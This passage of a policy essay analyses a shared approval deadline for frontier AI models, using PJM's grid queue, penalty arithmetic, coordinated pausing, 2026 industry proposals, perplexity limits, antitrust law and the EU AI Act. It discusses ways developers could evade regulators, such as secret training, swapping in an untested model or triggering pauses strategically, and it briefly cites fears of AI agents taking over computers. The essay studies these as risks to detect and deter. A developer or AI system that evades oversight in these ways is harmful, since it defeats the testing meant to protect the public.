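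PJM lets some applicants finish their paperwork after the cut-off. Its staff check each application for missing information, the developer corrects the application, and the staff check it again. Of the 811 applications, 715 eventually qualified for study, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026). PJM said it was encouraged by their quality, but its checks at this stage cover technical information, land and deposits, so they do not show whether the applications were better than they would have been under the old rule.

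An AI regulator would have to decide whether companies could repair a model after 30 June. If they could, some would submit an unfinished model to secure their place, then complete the safety work in July. If they could not, a company that found a fault on 1 July might say nothing and hope that the evaluators missed it. The regulator could compromise by allowing repairs to faults that a company reports itself, but moving a model out of the group if its required safety tests were missing at the cut-off.

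That check would need a penalty behind it. In the earlier example of a company that could not finish careful work by June, rushing to meet the cut-off was worth $16 billion, and submitting in August was worth $13.5 billion. Suppose the regulator catches a share r of unfinished submissions. The company then has to complete its work and submit late, and it also pays a penalty F, in billions of dollars. Rushing pays if:

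(1 − r) × 16 + r × (13.5 − F) > 13.5

With no penalty, the company rushes unless the regulator catches every unfinished model, because being caught leaves it no worse off than if it hadn't rushed. If the regulator catches half, the penalty has to be more than $2.5 billion to deter the company. If it catches four in five, $625 million is enough. FERC's deposits and withdrawal penalties have a similar purpose on a far smaller scale. An AI regulator could impose an extra wait instead of a fine.

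### Crowded reviewers

The rush at PJM left its staff with too little time. Under the 2021 rules, they had five business days to acknowledge a request, review it and tell the developer what was missing, and another five to check the developer's response. If the 691 requests in the last window of the table had come in evenly over six months, staff would have received five or six per business day. Instead they received 289 on the final day and had to review almost 60 a day to meet the deadline. They also had to start on requests for the next window, which opened the following morning.

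PJM repeatedly asked FERC to waive its review deadlines. In March 2021 FERC granted another waiver but told PJM to fix the rule. Watson's filing three months later proposed longer review periods and a "soft close" on 10 March and 10 September, about three weeks before each window ended. An AI regulator could similarly ask for a company's documents and access to a nearly finished model several weeks before the cut-off. Evaluators could then prepare their tests and find missing information before everything else arrived.

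Crowding may have affected the 2026 group as well. PJM's *Cycle 01 Application Reminders* (2026) set out a 90-day application phase before the studies. Counted from the cut-off, that phase would have ended in late July, but by then PJM expected to start the studies on 28 September, 154 days after the cut-off (Lauver, 2026, *Cycle Schedule Update*). Staff were still making their second round of checks in late June, and PJM had considered skipping some introductory meetings with applicants. The last-minute rush may not have caused the delay, though, because PJM had said in the spring that the timetable depended on the previous group. PJM is now trying an AI tool from Google's Tapestry to help staff review large amounts of application data.

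Order No. 2023 also penalizes operators for late studies. Previously, they only had to make "reasonable efforts" to finish on time. White & Case explain that operators now owe $1,000 for each business day that a group study is late and $2,500 for each day that a more detailed study is late, subject to grace periods and a cap. The money goes to the developers who have been waiting. An operator that finishes a poor study on time does not owe these fees.

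The same problem could affect an AI regulator that had promised a decision by 31 December. The regulator would receive far fewer submissions than PJM, but each frontier model may need months of testing, and evaluators would have to test them all at once. Hurried testing would also give companies less reason to take care, because a rushed model would be more likely to pass.

Moving the approval date would be safer than approving models after incomplete tests. Under a first-come rule, delaying one model can give a rival a head start, so the delayed model's developer will press the regulator to decide quickly. Under a shared deadline, the regulator can move the date for the whole group without changing which model goes on sale first, much as PJM started its studies later for everyone. The companies would still lose sales while they waited, and they might jointly press for a quick decision.

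## Getting rival developers onto one schedule

PJM and the FDA can hold companies to a schedule because companies need PJM's permission to connect a power plant to its grid and the FDA's permission to sell a new drug in the United States. AI developers need no similar permission to release a model there. A shared deadline would therefore need an authority to set the date, a penalty for releasing early, a way to detect unreported training, and enough evaluators to test a whole group of models at once. In 2026 developers proposed several ways to slow down together, but none included a common date.

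### Setting the date and enforcing it

Larks would put an American regulator in charge of the schedule and suggests the Federal Reserve and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission as models for its governance. Members of both serve fixed terms, which would make it harder for a president to change the schedule to help a favoured company. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* would let other countries run their own regulators, defer to the American one, or share one, as EU members do for many medicines.

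Companies could also set the date themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slower pace. A leading company benefits from a slowdown that keeps every developer in its current position. It gains less from a common approval date, which takes away its head start. But it could still propose a cut-off date that suited its own training timetable and inconvenienced its rivals.

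Larks would penalise developers that ignore the schedule by cutting off their access to American customers. This should work well against early release, because a company cannot secretly sell a product to millions of people. Fines would have to be very large to do the same. In the worked example a head start is worth $5 billion, while the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. For a company with Anthropic's October revenue rate of $81 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $2.4 billion, so it would still gain by releasing early.

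### Detecting unreported training

A company could also start training before 1 January, or exceed the size limit, and keep the resulting model for internal use. Customers would see nothing. Suppose this is worth $2 billion to the company, the regulator detects it with probability d, and a company that is caught loses the benefit and pays a penalty F, in billions of dollars. Cheating then pays if:

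(1 − d) × 2 > d × F

If the regulator catches half of such cases, the penalty must be at least $2 billion to deter the company. If it catches one in four, the penalty must be at least $6 billion, and if it catches nine in ten, about $220 million is enough. Better detection therefore helps a great deal when a regulator cannot impose enormous fines.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) lists several ways to monitor developers. Employees could report violations to a trusted outside body. An auditor or regulator could have the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. Cloud providers could change their terms of service to let them cut off computing power during a pause, although this would have little effect on a developer that owned its data centres.

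Outside evaluators with access to a company might notice if it began a large training run early. Anthropic let METR review its internal data and interview its staff, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, WPXI reports. If outsiders can measure a company's pace this closely, they can probably also tell when it has started a frontier training run. But they can check only the companies that admit them, and a developer determined to cheat could hide a project from them.

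The regulator also has to check that the model on sale is the one it tested. Alaga and Schuett note that outside evaluators examined a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI released. A regulator could compare the tested and released models' answers to a secret set of questions. It could also record a hash of the approved model and have the company supplying the computing power check the released model against it. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's parameters, and it changes if any of them changes. Any further training would change the hash, so this check would work best if every update needed approval.

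### Testing a whole group at once

Larks suggests that staff design tests for six months and apply them for the next six, which keeps everyone busy only if both jobs need about the same amount of labour. If testing the group takes 600 person-months and designing the tests takes another 600, the regulator needs 100 people all year. If designing the tests takes only 200, the regulator needs 33 people in the first half of the year and 100 in the second. In that case, 67 people could do both jobs if submissions were spread evenly through the year under a first-come rule.

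*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* predicts that later submissions will even out the work somewhat. But models that narrowly miss the June date would arrive just as the evaluators started on the main group. The regulator could test them the following spring, when it has staff to spare, but a longer wait would make companies more anxious to meet the cut-off.

The supply of evaluators has grown since 2023, when Alaga and Schuett thought only ARC Evals (now METR) could test models for several developers. But every company would need the same specialists in July, and the four organisations OpenAI chose as embedded assessors may not employ enough of them. Alaga and Schuett also mention large audit firms such as KPMG and Deloitte, which could subcontract the technical work. Using these firms would help with management and legal matters but would not increase the number of people who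 know how to test a frontier model.

A law that gave evaluators six months and a right to use each model would deal with their complaints about time and access. It would not by itself provide the money for the larger tests or the trained staff to run them, so the regulator would need to start hiring well before the first cut-off date.

### Pausing after a failed test

Alaga and Schuett propose that developers stop together when a model fails a test, whatever the date. Their scheme has five steps:

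1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or deploying similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
3. The developer, an auditor or a regulator notifies the other developers, who pause the same kinds of work.
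4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably under outside supervision.
5. Developers resume once they reach a safety threshold, which may need to be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The paper does not specify the thresholds or what makes two models similar enough for both to stop. It describes four ways to organise the scheme.

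| Version | Who tests the models | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| **Contract between developers** | An outside auditor | The developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| **Mutual auditor** | One auditor for all of them | The auditor | The auditor |
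| **Law** | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor particularly promising because developers might accept it before governments are ready to legislate, though they think the law should eventually require pauses. In a survey they cite, 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

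Coordinated pausing still rewards finishing early until a model fails. A company that passes in January can sell in January. If a rival then fails in March, the auditor stops everyone and later lets them all resume together. The scheme therefore produces a common date, but only after a failure and without giving anyone time to plan for it.

A pause for everyone also means that a company that fails loses time but keeps its position, whereas its rivals would pull ahead if it had to stop alone. That should make companies more willing to admit a bad result, which would ease the pressure that Karnofsky described inside Anthropic to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. But it also gives companies less reason to be careful. Alaga and Schuett argue that the scheme would still improve safety overall, because every developer would want the others to pass and would have reason to share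 safety research with them. This seems most plausible with a handful of developers, each of which would cause a large share of the pauses.

Developers might also misuse the trigger. A leader could provoke a pause to hold back its competitors, or a company that had fallen behind could provoke one to catch up. A date fixed in advance prevents this because nobody can trigger it. But a shared deadline holds back safe models for months even when no company has found anything wrong, a delay that coordinated pausing avoids. Both arrangements could also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities if companies spent the waiting time improving their algorithms.

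### The 2026 proposals

Employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but left open when or how to use it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing these tools before the government became involved.

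By September Amodei thought the slowdown itself was necessary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cited the growing use of AI to build new AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over computers across the internet. He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
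- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei's second step could include a shared deadline, but he did not propose one. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. Altman agreed with the call for a slower pace and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk supported Amodei but later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version would delay sales but not restrict internal use, which is also the main gap in Larks's plan.

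Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump's opposition is a serious obstacle because Larks's regulator would need an act of Congress and a government willing to refuse approval to American companies. Alberto also reports a hostile reaction in China, where the *Global Times* newspaper accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance.

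Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies on 29 September. The voluntary accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police", covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Amodei says it also recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Embedded evaluators could help enforce a shared deadline, but neither the accord nor its December milestones set one.

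OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of coordination on 22 November, in which developers would agree on common limits and not cross them until they had better ways of understanding and monitoring AI. Altman backed him, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word or piece of a word. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

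Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once scores fell below 0.8. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects more between 0.68 and 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. A limit based on this score could catch improvements in algorithms that a cap on computing power would miss, which is why a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought it much better than computing power alone.

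Comparing companies is difficult, though. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their perplexity per token look lower. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, the first averages 0.90 per token, while the second averages 0.75 and appears to have passed the 0.8 mark. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, if the companies used the same passages and had kept them out of training.

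Common limits would remove the reward for racing past a certain point, because a company that reached the limit first would have to wait there with everyone else. But a company could still gain by reaching it first and selling the resulting model. Pachocki tied further progress to a safety milestone, so nobody would know in advance how long the wait would be.

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with five principles for laws covering frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the principles would let regulators block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Regulators could also stop companies from passing capability thresholds unless safety improved to match, though Amodei didn't suggest values for the thresholds. Another principle would limit how fast AI systems can build their successors by writing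 his proposed wait of 60 to 90 days into law. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

The speed limit applies to each company separately. With a 60-day wait, a company that finished its model on 31 January could use it for this purpose from 1 April, and a company that finished on 29 June would have to wait until 28 August. The first company would keep its whole five-month lead.

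The limit would still be a useful addition to a shared deadline. In an earlier example, a company rushed because skipping three months of safety work let it start internal use three months sooner. If every company had to wait 60 days and could do safety work in the meantime, skipping that work would bring internal use forward by only about a month. With a 90-day wait, the company would gain almost nothing.

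Critics such as Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want more than a delay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that they have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei would let states adopt stricter rules than the federal ones, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Stricter state rules could complicate a shared deadline. If California added its own tests and approved models in order of arrival, companies would have a reason to race for the Californian market even if they all had the same federal approval date.

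### Antitrust law and agreements on timing

Developers could agree on a common date without waiting for Congress, but they might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar rule. A promise not to sell new models before 31 December would keep products from customers for months. It could also raise the companies' profits, since a shared deadline in the worked example makes each company $2 billion better off than a race does. A prosecutor could argue that this gain was the purpose of the agreement.

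Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe structures, because Congress had decided in favour of competition. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, partly by agreeing to install them on a uniform date. The companies settled without admitting the charge. Competitors who set a shared date can use it to delay safety improvements as well as to make time for them.

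The companies would have some arguments of their own. Courts judge many agreements by weighing their effects on competition, and they often accept joint safety standards that help customers compare products. In the worked example, the companies earn more because fewer of their models fail, and the price stays the same. They could also point out that they would still compete on performance. These arguments would be stronger for an agreement to use the same tests than for one to hold back finished products.

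Alaga and Schuett, who are not antitrust experts, suggest that developers make separate commitments without discussing them, or communicate only through an auditor. They also advise against punishing companies that refuse to take part, and recommend consulting the competition authorities. Communicating through an auditor might not protect developers legally, because a court can infer an agreement if each company signs on the understanding that its rivals will do the same. Truly separate commitments would be legally safer, but they would not reassure a company that fears slowing down alone.

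The Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' informal approval does not make an illegal agreement lawful, so a common date added to the White House accord could still expose the companies to lawsuits. Congress could exempt the agreement or set the date itself, in which case the companies would be obeying the law. The companies can lobby for such a law together, since American antitrust law generally protects joint requests to the government. Larks's plan avoids most of this antitrust risk because a regulator sets the dates.

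### What the EU's deadline rewarded

The EU AI Act already sets fixed dates for general-purpose models, but regulators do not have to approve a model before it goes on sale. The duties began on 2 August 2025. Developers have to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, and those with the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce serious risks. Models placed on the EU market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while those released on or after it have to comply from the start.

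A company that released a model on 1 August could therefore gain two years by being a day early. This is nearly the opposite of Larks's deadline, which does not reward early submission. The exemption was reasonable for models that people were already using, but it gave a company with a nearly finished model a reason to hurry.

The incentive to release before the date does not seem to have been strong. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later, so both released a major model just after the date rather than just before it. They may have had little to gain from releasing earlier, because both had signed a voluntary code covering much the same duties, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. The Commission's guidance also treats further training by the same developer as part of the original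 model's life, so an updated version of an older model might keep the extra time to comply. These are only two releases, though, and other companies may have hurried.

An exemption from Larks's plan would be worth far more, because a model released just before the rules began could stay on sale while its rivals waited until 31 December. The regulator could prevent a rush by exempting only models released before the government announced the plan and requiring newer ones above the size limit to join the first group.
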